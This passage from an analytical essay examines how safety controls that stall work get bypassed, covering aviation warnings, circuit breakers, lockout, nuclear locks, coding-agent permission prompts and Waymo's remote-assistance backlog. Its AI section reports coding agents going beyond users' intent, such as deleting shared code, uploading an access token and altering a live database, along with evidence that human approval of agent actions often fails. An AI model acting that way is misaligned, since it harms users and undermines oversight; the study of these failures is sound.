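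The warnings were still off when the weather changed. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the crew's decision to continue visual flight into worsening visibility and their failure to climb away immediately, and listed routine use of the switch as a contributing factor. Other Alaskan crews had flown with their warnings off. AVweb's *TAWS Turned Off Before Crash* reports that the pilot of a sightseeing plane had done so before a 2015 crash near Ketchikan that killed all nine people on board. Aviation Week's *The Crosscheck* reports that pilots complained the constant warnings distracted them at 500 feet.

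After Togiak, the NTSB asked for the required design to be changed so that warnings would not stay silent indefinitely if a pilot forgot to switch them back on. This would limit how long the bypass lasts, whereas a progress guarantee limits how long the wait lasts. The NTSB also again asked the aviation regulator to find ways to reduce nuisance warnings. With only a time limit, the same warnings would return every few minutes on a low flight, and the pilot would probably press the switch again.

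### A system that waits until the last moment

The US Air Force had a similar problem with the F-16 fighter. The aircraft's older ground-collision system could only warn the pilot to pull up, and a former pilot writing for Fighter Sweep recalls nuisance alarms and false commands. The newer Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, can fly the aircraft. According to the Air Force's Air Combat Command, when the software predicts a crash, it first prompts the pilot to act. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the aircraft upright, starts a steep climb, and hands control back.

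According to Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery*, the designers' first priority was that the system do no harm, their second that it not interfere with the pilot, and their third that it prevent collisions. Interference would include taking over during low-level flying, close formation or mock combat, when pilots deliberately fly near the ground or other aircraft. The engineering paper *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* also ranks preventing nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft.

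This order makes sense if pilots can turn the device off. Defence Blog reports that they do have an override, so the designers needed their consent. A more cautious system would intervene earlier and might, in theory, save a few more aircraft, but it would also interrupt good pilots in the middle of manoeuvres they had chosen. The existing system may fail to prevent some crashes because it is designed not to interfere.

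Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with 12 saves and 13 surviving pilots, though this is the manufacturer's count. The potential benefit is large because flying a controllable aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024), written for the Air Force Research Laboratory.

The contrast with Alaska suggests that designing for uninterrupted work helps a control survive, but it doesn't prove this, because the two systems differ in many other ways. Auto GCAS intervenes as well as warns, and an air force has more authority over its pilots than a regulator has over a small airline. A count of saves also doesn't show how often pilots switch the system off.

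### Two stock market circuit breakers

A market circuit breaker stops all trading after a steep fall in prices, to give investors time to think. Chinese exchanges began using one on 4 January 2016. A 5% fall in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall ended trading for the day. The index reached both limits on the first afternoon. On 7 January it reached both again, and the market closed within half an hour of opening. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening.

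The United States introduced its own breaker after the 1987 crash and still has it. A 7% fall in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, now stops trading for 15 minutes. A 13% fall stops it for another 15 minutes, and a 20% fall ends the day. The 7% limit stopped trading on four days in March 2020. Each time the market reopened on schedule and did not reach the next limit that day.

Neither circuit breaker stalled anyone in the strict sense, because traders always knew when the market would reopen. The Chinese breaker had a firm time limit on every halt but was removed after four trading days, so it is a counterexample to any simple version of the claim that liveness guarantees help controls survive.

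The spacing of the limits probably mattered more. After a Chinese halt, prices had to fall only another two percentage points before the market closed until the next day. In the American system, the first and second halts are six points apart, and even the second lasts only 15 minutes. A Chinese investor who feared being unable to sell had reason to sell at once, and each sale brought the closure nearer. Economists call this a magnet effect, and the Chinese regulator mentioned it when explaining the suspension. If the regulator was right, the breaker was making the panic worse, so it failed on safety as well as on progress.

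The American circuit breaker has also been changed. In October 1997 it closed the market early after a fall of about 7%. Many people thought this unnecessary, and the next year the authorities raised the thresholds to falls of 10%, 20% and 30%. They lowered them again in 2013, after a sudden crash in 2010 had failed to trigger a halt. The 1998 change counts as a weakening of the control, and it came after the control had blocked more trading than people would accept.

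A comparison of two countries is weak evidence. Chinese exchanges already had a 10% daily limit on the price movement of most shares, and investors could not sell shares on the day they bought them. These rules may have made the circuit breaker less useful and made investors more afraid of being trapped.

### A padlock with no time limit

Lockout is a harder case for the bypass claim. Before repairing a conveyor, a mechanic cuts off its power, locks the switch off with a personal padlock and keeps the key. If five people work on the conveyor, each adds a lock, and nobody can restore the power until all five have come off. American law has required this procedure since 1990, though it allows a warning tag instead where a lock is impractical or the employer can show that a tag protects people equally well. The law sets no limit on how long a lock may stay in place. If a mechanic goes home with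 the key, production may stop until the lock is removed.

The model may explain why lockout lasts. The machine would crush the person who holds the key, so the operator's share of the harm is close to 100%. The employer loses production, but can't restart the machine without cutting off a lock with a worker's name on it and risking a fine. Personal danger and strong penalties can apparently keep a control in place even when it stalls work.

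Workplaces do bypass lockout, however. Almost every year, the lockout rule is among the ten that US workplace inspectors most often cite employers for breaking. Citations don't measure how many employers comply, but they show that a rule can survive for decades while many workplaces ignore it.

The rule also includes ways for work to continue. If the owner of a lock has left, the employer may remove it under a written procedure, which must include confirming that the owner is off the site, making all reasonable efforts to reach them, and making sure they know before they start work again. Workers may also take the locks off briefly to test or position a machine, and small routine adjustments during normal production are exempt if something else protects the worker. Operators in the German study defeated their interlocks for these kinds of jobs. Lockout is therefore evidence that a control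 can last without a deadline, but it leaves open whether one can last without a way for work to continue.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

American weapons designers have two requirements for a nuclear weapon, which they call "always" and "never". It must always work when the president orders its use, which is a liveness requirement, and never work otherwise, which is a safety requirement. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe so that nobody could arm one without a code. Such a lock could cause an extremely serious stall, because an officer with a valid order but no code would be unable to arm the weapon.

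Bruce Blair, a former launch officer for the Air Force's silo-based long-range Minuteman missiles, wrote in 2004 that Strategic Air Command had made a similar control ineffective by setting the missiles' codes to eight zeros. He said the command left them that way until 1977 because it worried more about delaying a wartime launch than about an unauthorised one. The Air Force denied this in 2014, telling Congress that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable or launch a Minuteman missile. Blair stood by his account, and public evidence doesn't settle the dispute.

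If Blair is right, commanders bypassed the lock because they feared a stall, not in response to one, so a record of past waiting times would not have predicted the bypass. If the Air Force is right, the lock stayed in place despite the same fear.

American nuclear weapons still have coded locks, and Blair himself says that real codes replaced the zeros in 1977. The locks probably survived because political leaders wanted them and had authority over the people who found them inconvenient. Few companies watch their approval gates as determinedly.

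### What accident reports leave out

Much of what people know about bypasses comes from accidents, such as the crash near Togiak and the train incident near Wootton Bassett. Investigators examine a control closely when somebody has died or nearly died, but seldom after an uneventful day.

This makes it hard to tell how dangerous a bypass is. Suppose pilots make 10,000 low flights and switch the warnings off on 9,000 of them. Ten flights crash, nine of them with the warnings off. The crash rate is one in 1,000 whether the warnings are on or off. If pilots had switched the warnings off on only 5,000 flights, the same ten crashes would make the crash rate nine times as high with the warnings off as with them on. Accident reports cover only the crashes, so the number of flights without a crash has to come from another source.

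*Hageland Aviation Cessna 208B Grand Caravan* (Frantz, 2018), a presentation for the NTSB on the Togiak crash, notes that the crew of a second company flight had also silenced their warnings. That flight did not crash, and the crew's use of the switch would probably have gone unrecorded, as such cases normally do, if the other plane had not crashed.

Rasmussen described a related trap. Workers modify procedures so routinely that, after any accident, investigators can easily find someone who broke a formal rule. The violation then looks like the cause, although people may have been breaking the same rule for years without harm, and others may have broken it elsewhere that day.

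The missing cases matter even more for the bypass claim. Accident reports leave out the people who waited at a stalled control. They also tend to miss harm caused by the waiting itself, and controls that people removed because of false alarms without hurting anyone. These reports can show that stalls sometimes lead to bypass, but not whether they do so more often than false alarms or the effort of using a control.

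The smoke alarm trials avoided this problem because the researchers started with installed alarms and went back to test them, whether or not there had been a fire. A comparable test of stalling would install the same approval gate in a few hundred offices, add a time limit to the gates in a randomly chosen half, and check a year later which gates people still used.

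## What do users do when an AI coding agent keeps asking for permission?

Most users approve almost every request, and many then set the agent to ask less often or never. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 97% of permission prompts and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with no prompts. In a test, only about one person in seven refused a clearly dangerous command. Fatigue and hard-to-read prompts explain part of this. Stalling probably matters too, since an agent that needs approval can't get far while its user is away, but the evidence for this is weaker.

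### What the prompt asks

A coding agent takes a request in ordinary language, such as "find out why some customers get two invoices", then reads files, edits the program, runs tests, and tries again if they fail. It does much of this by running commands on the user's computer, where a command can also delete files or send them to a stranger.

Claude Code originally let the agent read files freely but asked the user before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. Each prompt is an approval gate, but unlike the gate on the customer database, the reviewer is usually the person who wants the work done, and that person can also turn the prompts off.

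Permission prompts guard against real mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes agents that deleted shared copies of code after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to alter a live database. In each case the agent was trying to help but went further than the user intended.

Users often have little information when they answer a permission prompt. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of permission systems, found that most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. The command may run a script with an unremarkable name, and the user can't tell what the script does without opening it.

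### Standing permissions

Many Claude Code users give the agent permission in advance. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, as of June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands (text commands the agent runs on the computer) run without a prompt. Five per cent allowed every shell command. Another 43% allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad because an interpreter will run whatever program the agent writes. The share of users with a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

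The 5% and 43% add up to nearly 49.5%, so they are probably shares of all active users. In that case, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. If they are instead shares of the people with rules, about 24% of users had a very broad rule.

Anthropic also found that 62% of users had either used the mode without permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. A single click is enough to count, so this figure doesn't measure how many people usually work that way. The share of interactive sessions that start without permission prompts, 25%, is a better measure of habit, although heavy users contribute more sessions.

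A broad rule that approves commands in advance bypasses the permission prompts, because they stay on but the riskiest commands no longer trigger them. Starting the agent with prompts turned off is closer to removing them, and a user working alone can do this easily because they need nobody's consent.

OpenAI saw the same habits among users of its own agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that some users switch to a mode with no enforced limits, some write overly broad rules, and some approve commands they don't fully understand. In OpenAI's internal traffic, a "sizable minority" of users allowed every command beginning with "python". These users work at an AI company, so ignorance of the risk is unlikely to be the main reason.

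### What a 97% approval rate can show

A high approval rate does not by itself prove carelessness. If one prompt in 1,000 contains a dangerous command, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of prompts, and someone who approves 97% refuses about 30 times as many as they should. OpenAI's automated reviewer approved 713 of 720 actions (99%) in an illustrative sample, so it would seem more careless than Claude Code's users if judged by approval rate alone.

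The approval rate reported by Anthropic rose from 93% in March 2026 to 97% in August. Users may have become less attentive, or the agents may have proposed fewer commands worth refusing.

Users reject plans much more often than commands. They turn down 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes for whole tasks, so they don't simply approve whatever appears on the screen. But a plan is a draft, and rejecting it is a normal way to ask for changes, so the comparison doesn't show that users should have refused anything like 39% of the commands.

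People may also click quickly through some requests to save their attention for the ones that matter, which would be a reasonable way to work. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. About three quarters said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests.

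A third of them also said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after noticing that the requests were all similar. These are self-reports, and few people like to describe themselves as careless, so the true share may be higher.

### One dangerous command among the routine ones

If people save their attention for risky requests, they should notice a dangerous one. To test this, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew only that they were in a coding study, and they worked in an environment set up for it. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed.

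The testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%). Anthropic then gave the same commands to its automated check, in which an AI model reviews each action in place of the user. The check blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also gives the number of commands that only one of the two stopped, and the rest of the table can be calculated from that.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it |
|---|---:|---:|
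| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The check missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only six of those. Having these testers review the commands the check let through would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is the most direct evidence of fatigue, although each tester saw only one altered prompt, so the figures compare different people. Those who had answered 50 or more prompts may have clicked quickly from the start. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when to alter the prompt.

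Fatigue within the session also doesn't explain most of the failure, because about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early on. Perhaps they had learned to click through prompts in earlier work, couldn't understand the command, or didn't care what happened to a test environment.

The last possibility seriously limits the study. A developer who approves the wrong command on a real project may lose a week's work, but these testers had nothing of their own to lose. Knowing they were being evaluated might have made them more careful, but they were also being paid to get through a coding task. People working on their own code would probably catch more than 13.6%, though the study can't show how many more.

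Anthropic was also studying its own product, and it published the result while announcing that the automated check would become the default. Its earlier tests were less favorable to the check, which in March missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overreached. Real overreach is harder to spot than an obviously dangerous command because it usually looks like a sensible next step. Anthropic wrote then that the check was "arguably a regression" for somebody who reviews every action carefully. The tester study compares the check with how people ordinarily click through permission prompts, so its result and Anthropic's earlier statement can both be true.

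People can do much better in other conditions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant for a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the user's request, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve or reject each action individually blocked 59.6% of this overreach.

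That is more than four times the rate among Anthropic's testers, but the tasks were very different. The prompts described each action in plain language, there were only 18 of them, and more than a third should have been refused. Any of these differences could explain the gap.

Fatigue does not easily explain another of Yan's results. A second group first wrote standing rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most of them wanted to decide case by case. They then saw about 11 prompts on average, compared with 18 in the group that saw every action, yet they approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the other group. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel that they had already dealt with the risk. The two groups are not strictly comparable, because the prompts people saw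 in the second group depended on their own rules and Yan assigned the later recruits only to that group.

### Sessions in which something went wrong

Anthropic also looked for harm in real use. From May to June 2026, it took sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data, and had a model grade how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested it. Unrequested harm at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check.

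These percentages have the same problem as accident reports, because they leave out the sessions that nobody flagged. If the safety systems flagged 40 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 120 of every 10,000 automated ones, serious harm would occur in about 2.5 manual sessions per 10,000 and 2.9 automated ones, and manual approval would be slightly safer overall. I invented these flagging rates to show how much the comparison depends on them.

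Users also choose the mode to suit the work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer accounts published by Anthropic, describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who goes back to checking each action by hand when working on live infrastructure. If others do the same, manual sessions will contain more chances to do serious damage than auto mode sessions, however carefully people review each action.

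*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files. User review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the user had approved a prompt that gave too little information (some reports involved both). So uninformative prompts contribute to harm even when users answer them. Because the reports cover only incidents, they can't show how much riskier sessions without prompts are.

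### How habits change with experience

Users give the agent more freedom as they use it more. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages. The most common reason, at 32% of interruptions, was to correct the agent or supply missing technical context. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, had hung or was doing too much.

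Anthropic interprets this as users switching from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when it goes wrong. That is plausible, but part of the increase may occur simply because users without prompts have to interrupt the agent to stop it, while those who approve every step can refuse a prompt. Anthropic also suggests that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction, and that some of the shift may occur because the product starts everyone on manual approval. People who dislike the agent may also give up long before their 750th session, which would leave the more trusting users in the data.

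Anthropic argues from these findings that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action, because such a rule would create friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits". Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The figures support the claim that experienced users move away from approving each step, but they don't show that watching catches as many mistakes as approving does, and interrupting an agent a second after it deletes a file is too late to prevent the deletion. In May, Anthropic acknowledged that watching is also fallible, because it requires an attentive, technical user and because more ambitious commands make it harder to notice when an agent is going off track.

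### Tired of answering, or away from the desk

Each prompt delays a user at the keyboard by only a few seconds, but the repetition becomes a burden. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of working faster. If the user leaves for lunch, the agent stalls at the next prompt until they return.

OpenAI's sample gives a rough idea of how soon this happens. Of 10,000 actions, 720 would have needed a person's approval under the manual setting, or one in 14. If prompts arrive independently of each other, the chance that an agent gets through a task of 50 actions without one is

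$$(1 - 0.072)^{50} \approx 0.02.$$

Under the manual setting, a user who walks away from such a task will almost always return to find it unfinished. With automated review, only three of the 10,000 actions stopped to wait for a person, and the same calculation gives a 98.5% chance of an uninterrupted run. Real prompts probably come in clusters, which would raise the chance under the manual setting above 2%, but the difference would still be large.

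The companies do name stalling as a problem. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the March announcement of the automated check, says the drawback of manual approval is that "you can't kick off a large task and walk away". Trębacz and colleagues write that the restrictions often make long background sessions impossible. Both statements come from companies that make a replacement for manual approval, though, and neither company reports how many users dropped the prompts because of stalling.

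Timing data from real sessions don't settle the question either. In *TraceLab* (2026), a study of coding-agent workloads, sessions spent 92.3% of their time waiting for the user's next message. The median wait was 1.4 minutes, and one wait in ten lasted more than 20 minutes. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) examined 35,037 coding sessions in commercial use and found that the median session was running for 20% of its lifetime, and that some pauses lasted overnight. Both studies count any wait for approval together with pauses when the user may be reading the result, thinking, or asleep with the task finished.

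Two customers in Vorwerck's collection seem to have had different reasons for avoiding permission prompts. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, started an agent at ten in the evening. It ran until five, and he found three finished pieces of work the next morning. Manual approval would probably have stalled the agent before midnight, which could explain his choice. Chad Kunsman, the Gusto engineer who checks live infrastructure by hand, normally works with the agent in bursts of about twenty minutes and had no interest in longer runs. He still wanted to be rid of the prompts because they slowed him down while he was sitting there. Anthropic selected both customers, so their examples show only that both motives exist.

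Zhou first responded to the permission prompts by starting to build an automated check that approved the routine 90% of actions and sent the sensitive ones to a person. Anthropic had not yet released its own. Nuro's engineers hated supervising prompts, but the company considered skipping them too dangerous. This slightly supports the durability claim, because people who found a control unbearable still wanted some control, provided it let most of the work continue.

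As with the approval gate, a limit on waiting would help with the stalls but not the repeated interruptions. Claude Code already does something similar when no user is present. According to Anthropic's documentation, it denies any action that needs approval and doesn't already have it. This prevents the stall, although the job may fail.

Fewer prompts would help with both. Anthropic cut prompts by 84% with a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can work without asking. In August 2026 it also made the automated check the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, had already made a similar check the default for new users. Gomes and McPeak explain in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts. They report that only about 7% of chats with the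 new check are interrupted at all.

Some users want to keep the prompts. On Cursor's forum, in the thread *Cursor Settings > Agents > Run Mode*, a user who had deliberately chosen manual approval objected to being steered away from it. A staff member replied that most people with that setting click "Run" every time without thinking, but conceded that this user was an exception. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 22.4% refused to give blanket permission and preferred to be asked each time.

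Both companies therefore replaced a control that many users had already bypassed, which broadly fits the bypass claim. But the replacement reduces both interruptions and stalls, so we can't tell from its popularity which of them drove people away from the prompts. The companies could find out by checking whether users turn the prompts off after many in a row or after returning to an agent that has been idle for an hour.

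## What happens when an AI system waits for people who cannot answer fast enough?

When requests arrive faster than people can answer them, the backlog keeps growing, and a system that waits for an answer before acting will stall. This happened to Waymo's driverless taxis in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. A power failure darkened traffic lights, the cars sent remote staff a surge of requests for confirmation, and some cars stopped in the road while they waited. Three days later Waymo announced that it was loosening the check. California now requires operators of driverless cars to answer emergency officials within 30 seconds, but that law sets no time limit for answering requests from the cars themselves.

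### The evening of the blackout

Waymo's cars drive themselves, but a car can send a question to a remote assistant, who replies with advice that the software may accept or reject. The assistants don't watch the cars continuously. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars.

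Waymo's software treats an intersection with a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, the same rule human drivers follow. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the car sometimes requests confirmation from a remote assistant before it goes. This approval gate is fail-closed, meaning the car stays where it is until somebody answers.

On the Saturday before Christmas, a fire at an electrical substation cut off power to nearly a third of San Francisco. According to the timeline Waymo (2026) later gave a state regulator, the first traffic lights failed at about noon, and its cars handled them without notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests for confirmation rose well above their usual volume and answers slowed. Some cars waited at dark intersections and added to the congestion. At 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its taxi service and hurried to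 park its cars or call them back to the depot.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, by the regulator's definition, the car could not proceed without outside help. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and SFCTA, the county transportation authority, seem to have mistaken these stops for cars when they describe more than 1,500 stalled cars. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. People had to retrieve the remaining cars, 62 by the count Waymo gave KQED and at least 63 by SFCTA's.

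The number of stops is only a rough measure of the check's effect, because it includes stops in ordinary traffic jams and leaves out waits of less than two minutes. Waymo also reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so even if every long stop had been at a dark signal, there would have been fewer than one stop for every four crossings. Waymo at first declined to release the number of stops, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. Its later filing omits how many requests the cars sent and how long staff took to answer, so outsiders cannot calculate how overloaded the staff were.

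Much of the disruption affected people who had nothing to do with Waymo. One stopped car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that caused the blackout, according to SFCTA. There may have been more cases, since San Francisco told the regulator that its records could not give a comprehensive view.

The city's dispatchers called Waymo's emergency services hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo blamed the delays on the same surge in requests. The hotline was supposed to get stalled cars moving, but it was overloaded when the cars stalled. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that a Waymo manager conceded at a hearing in March that the company "did not perform well in that regard".

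### A queue near its limit

Since Waymo's actual request rates are unknown, some invented ones have to serve. Suppose that remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute, and that $\lambda$ requests arrive in an average minute. Let $T$ be the mean time in minutes from sending a request to getting the answer. If each request spends $T$ minutes in the system, then about $\lambda T$ requests are there at any moment, and a new one has to wait for all of them and then for its own answer. Each answer takes a twentieth of a minute, so

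$$T = \frac{\lambda T + 1}{20}, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad T = \frac{1}{20-\lambda}.$$

This is the simplest queue model, which treats the whole team as one worker who needs three seconds per answer. The last column of the table shows the same capacity divided among ten people who each need 30 seconds.

| Requests per minute | Share of capacity | Mean time, one quick worker | Mean time, ten people |
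|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 50% | 6 seconds | 30 seconds |
| 19 | 95% | 1 minute | 1 minute 20 seconds |
| 19.9 | 99.5% | 10 minutes | just over 10 minutes |
| 25 | 125% | keeps growing | keeps growing |

In the simple model, going from 10 requests a minute to 19 nearly doubles the work but makes the wait ten times as long. Adding another 0.9 requests a minute makes it ten times as long again. A manager who sees the staff coping at 95% of capacity may not realise that a small increase in requests would make the wait much longer.

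The model assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, that answering times vary at random with an exponential distribution, that staff take requests in order, and that no car withdraws its request. It also assumes that the rate lasts long enough for the queue to settle, which would take days at 19.9 requests a minute. An hour after starting with no backlog at that rate, the mean wait would still be only about two minutes.

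If 25 requests arrive each minute and the staff can answer only 20, the backlog keeps growing by five a minute. After an hour, 300 requests are waiting and a new one takes 15 minutes. The backlog also remains after the surge ends. The staff need another half hour to clear it if requests fall to 10 a minute, and five hours if they fall only to 19.

Noticing the surge early therefore helps a great deal, because after ten minutes of overload only 50 requests are waiting and a new one takes two and a half minutes. In San Francisco, Waymo took about 55 minutes from the start of the surge to suspend service. It has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals.

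City supervisors were also concerned that some of the remote assistants work in the Philippines, though their location probably made little difference to the delay. Waymo puts the median one-way connection time at about 150 milliseconds from its American centres and 250 milliseconds from those abroad. Both are tiny compared with a wait of several minutes for a free assistant.

### Why the requests arrive together

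Suppose 800 cars each send a request every 80 minutes on average, independently of one another. The staff then get an average of 10 requests a minute, half of what they can handle. By chance alone, a minute with 25 or more requests would occur about once every two weeks, and it would do little harm because the next minute would almost certainly be normal.

A blackout is different because it makes every car in the area more likely to need help at the same time, for hours. Requests average 25 a minute if each car sends one every 32 minutes instead of every 80. The staff then fall further behind every minute, even though no single car is behaving unusually. This problem would not have shown up in records from ordinary days. Even records from small blackouts might not have helped, since Waymo says its confirmation checks had worked well in those.

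AI agents in an office could overload a reviewer in the same way. If a change to the customer database leaves 200 agents without a clear next step, they may all request approval within a few minutes. A reviewer who usually gets one request an hour and needs a minute for each would take more than three hours to reach the last one.

Waiting can also produce more requests. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noticed that some stopped robotaxis were blocking others. If an assistant answers the second car in such a line first, it still can't move because the first car is in the way. Smith suspected that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could make delays compound beyond what a staff shortage alone would cause. He was speculating before Waymo had explained the backlog, but Waymo later told the city that it had created a kind of triage for operational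 problems.

### Whether a stopped car is safe

A car waiting at a dark signal meets the safety requirement behind the check, because it never enters the intersection without confirmation. But like the gate that refuses everything, it meets the requirement only by not acting. The requirement covers collisions in the intersection but not the delay to an ambulance stuck behind the car.

The term *minimal risk condition* comes from SAE J3016, the industry standard that sorts automated driving into levels, and means the state an automated car should reach when it can't continue its trip. At level 3, a person must be ready to take over, while a level 4 system has to reach a minimal risk condition without that help. Smith has argued for years that the standard needs a minimum requirement, so that a car can't satisfy it merely by stopping in traffic. If a car waits for remote assistance by pausing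 in an active lane in a way a human driver would not, Smith thinks level 3 is arguably the better classification. The car would then depend on a person to get it out of a dangerous place.

Such a floor could encourage cars to move when they should stay put. In October 2023 a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi stopped, then moved off again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). A rule that cars must always clear the lane would be a bad one. Smith's comparison with a human driver avoids this problem, because a careful driver would stay put after hitting somebody but would take their turn or pull over at a dark signal.

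Several cars stopped in the same intersection can close it, whereas one car waiting three minutes at a light is a nuisance. Smith therefore criticises designs that treat each car as independent. Waymo had a better fallback that evening, which was to tell the whole fleet to pull over and park, but it gave the order when the cars had already been waiting in traffic.

If driverless cars stop whenever their software is unsure, outsiders can also stop them easily. In 2023, activists did so by putting traffic cones on the cars' hoods.

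### Waymo loosens the check

In its December account, Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks "out of an abundance of caution" during its early deployment and was now refining them for a larger fleet. It would send cars information about power failures so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively". By March it could mark a whole region as blacked out. Wang (2026) reports in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that Waymo's product director told the city that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark traffic lights.

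This is good evidence for the bypass claim. Under the definition used here, weakening a control counts as removing it, and Waymo weakened this check within three days of a stall that it blamed on a backlog of requests. The check had lasted for years through smaller blackouts. Outside pressure probably contributed to the change, since Waymo didn't bear most of the harm from a blocked ambulance, but the mayor had personally contacted its chief executive to demand that the cars leave the streets.

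It is less clear that the change made the cars more dangerous. When a car has received information about a blackout, the blackout probably explains a dark signal, so a remote assistant's confirmation may be less necessary. How much protection was lost depends on how often remote assistants used to answer "no". If they almost never did, the check mostly added delay.

Queue arithmetic suggests why an owner would loosen a check before hiring enough people to keep it. If 25 requests arrive each minute and staff can answer 20, eliminating ten requests a minute brings the mean response time down to 12 seconds. Raising capacity to 30 a minute has the same effect, but it takes 50% more staff, most of whom would have little to do until the next blackout. Waymo told the city that it had also improved its staffing for large incidents, but couldn't say how many people it had added.

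Cars kept getting stuck in 2026, in circumstances that the blackout update doesn't cover. As Waymo expands to more cities, its cars reportedly keep meeting unexpected situations that they have no set response for (The Star, *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches*, 2026). In November, Waymo paused its San Francisco service after several cars caused jams on flooded streets (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). The federal road safety regulator found a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews, according to The Next Web's *Robotaxis are scaling faster than they can fix the problems*. The flood shows that fixing one problem that strands many cars at once leaves others in place, but it doesn't show how the cars would handle another large blackout.

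Waymo's cars also made the opposite mistake of continuing when they should have stopped. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) tightened its controls by barring the cars from the state's freeways, after repeated incidents in which they had driven into active construction zones. The department called this "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The blackout update is an unlikely cause of these incidents, because freeways don't have traffic lights at intersections.

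### Thirty seconds, for some requests

California passed a law on response times in 2024, more than a year before the blackout, and it took effect on 1 July 2026. Under the text published by FindLaw, emergency officials must be able to reach a remote worker within 30 seconds, either on a dedicated telephone line staffed by the operator or, if they are near a car, through a device in it. The worker must be able to immobilise the car, move it as the official directs, or let the official move it. If officials order driverless cars out of an area, the operator must pass the instruction to its fleet within two minutes.

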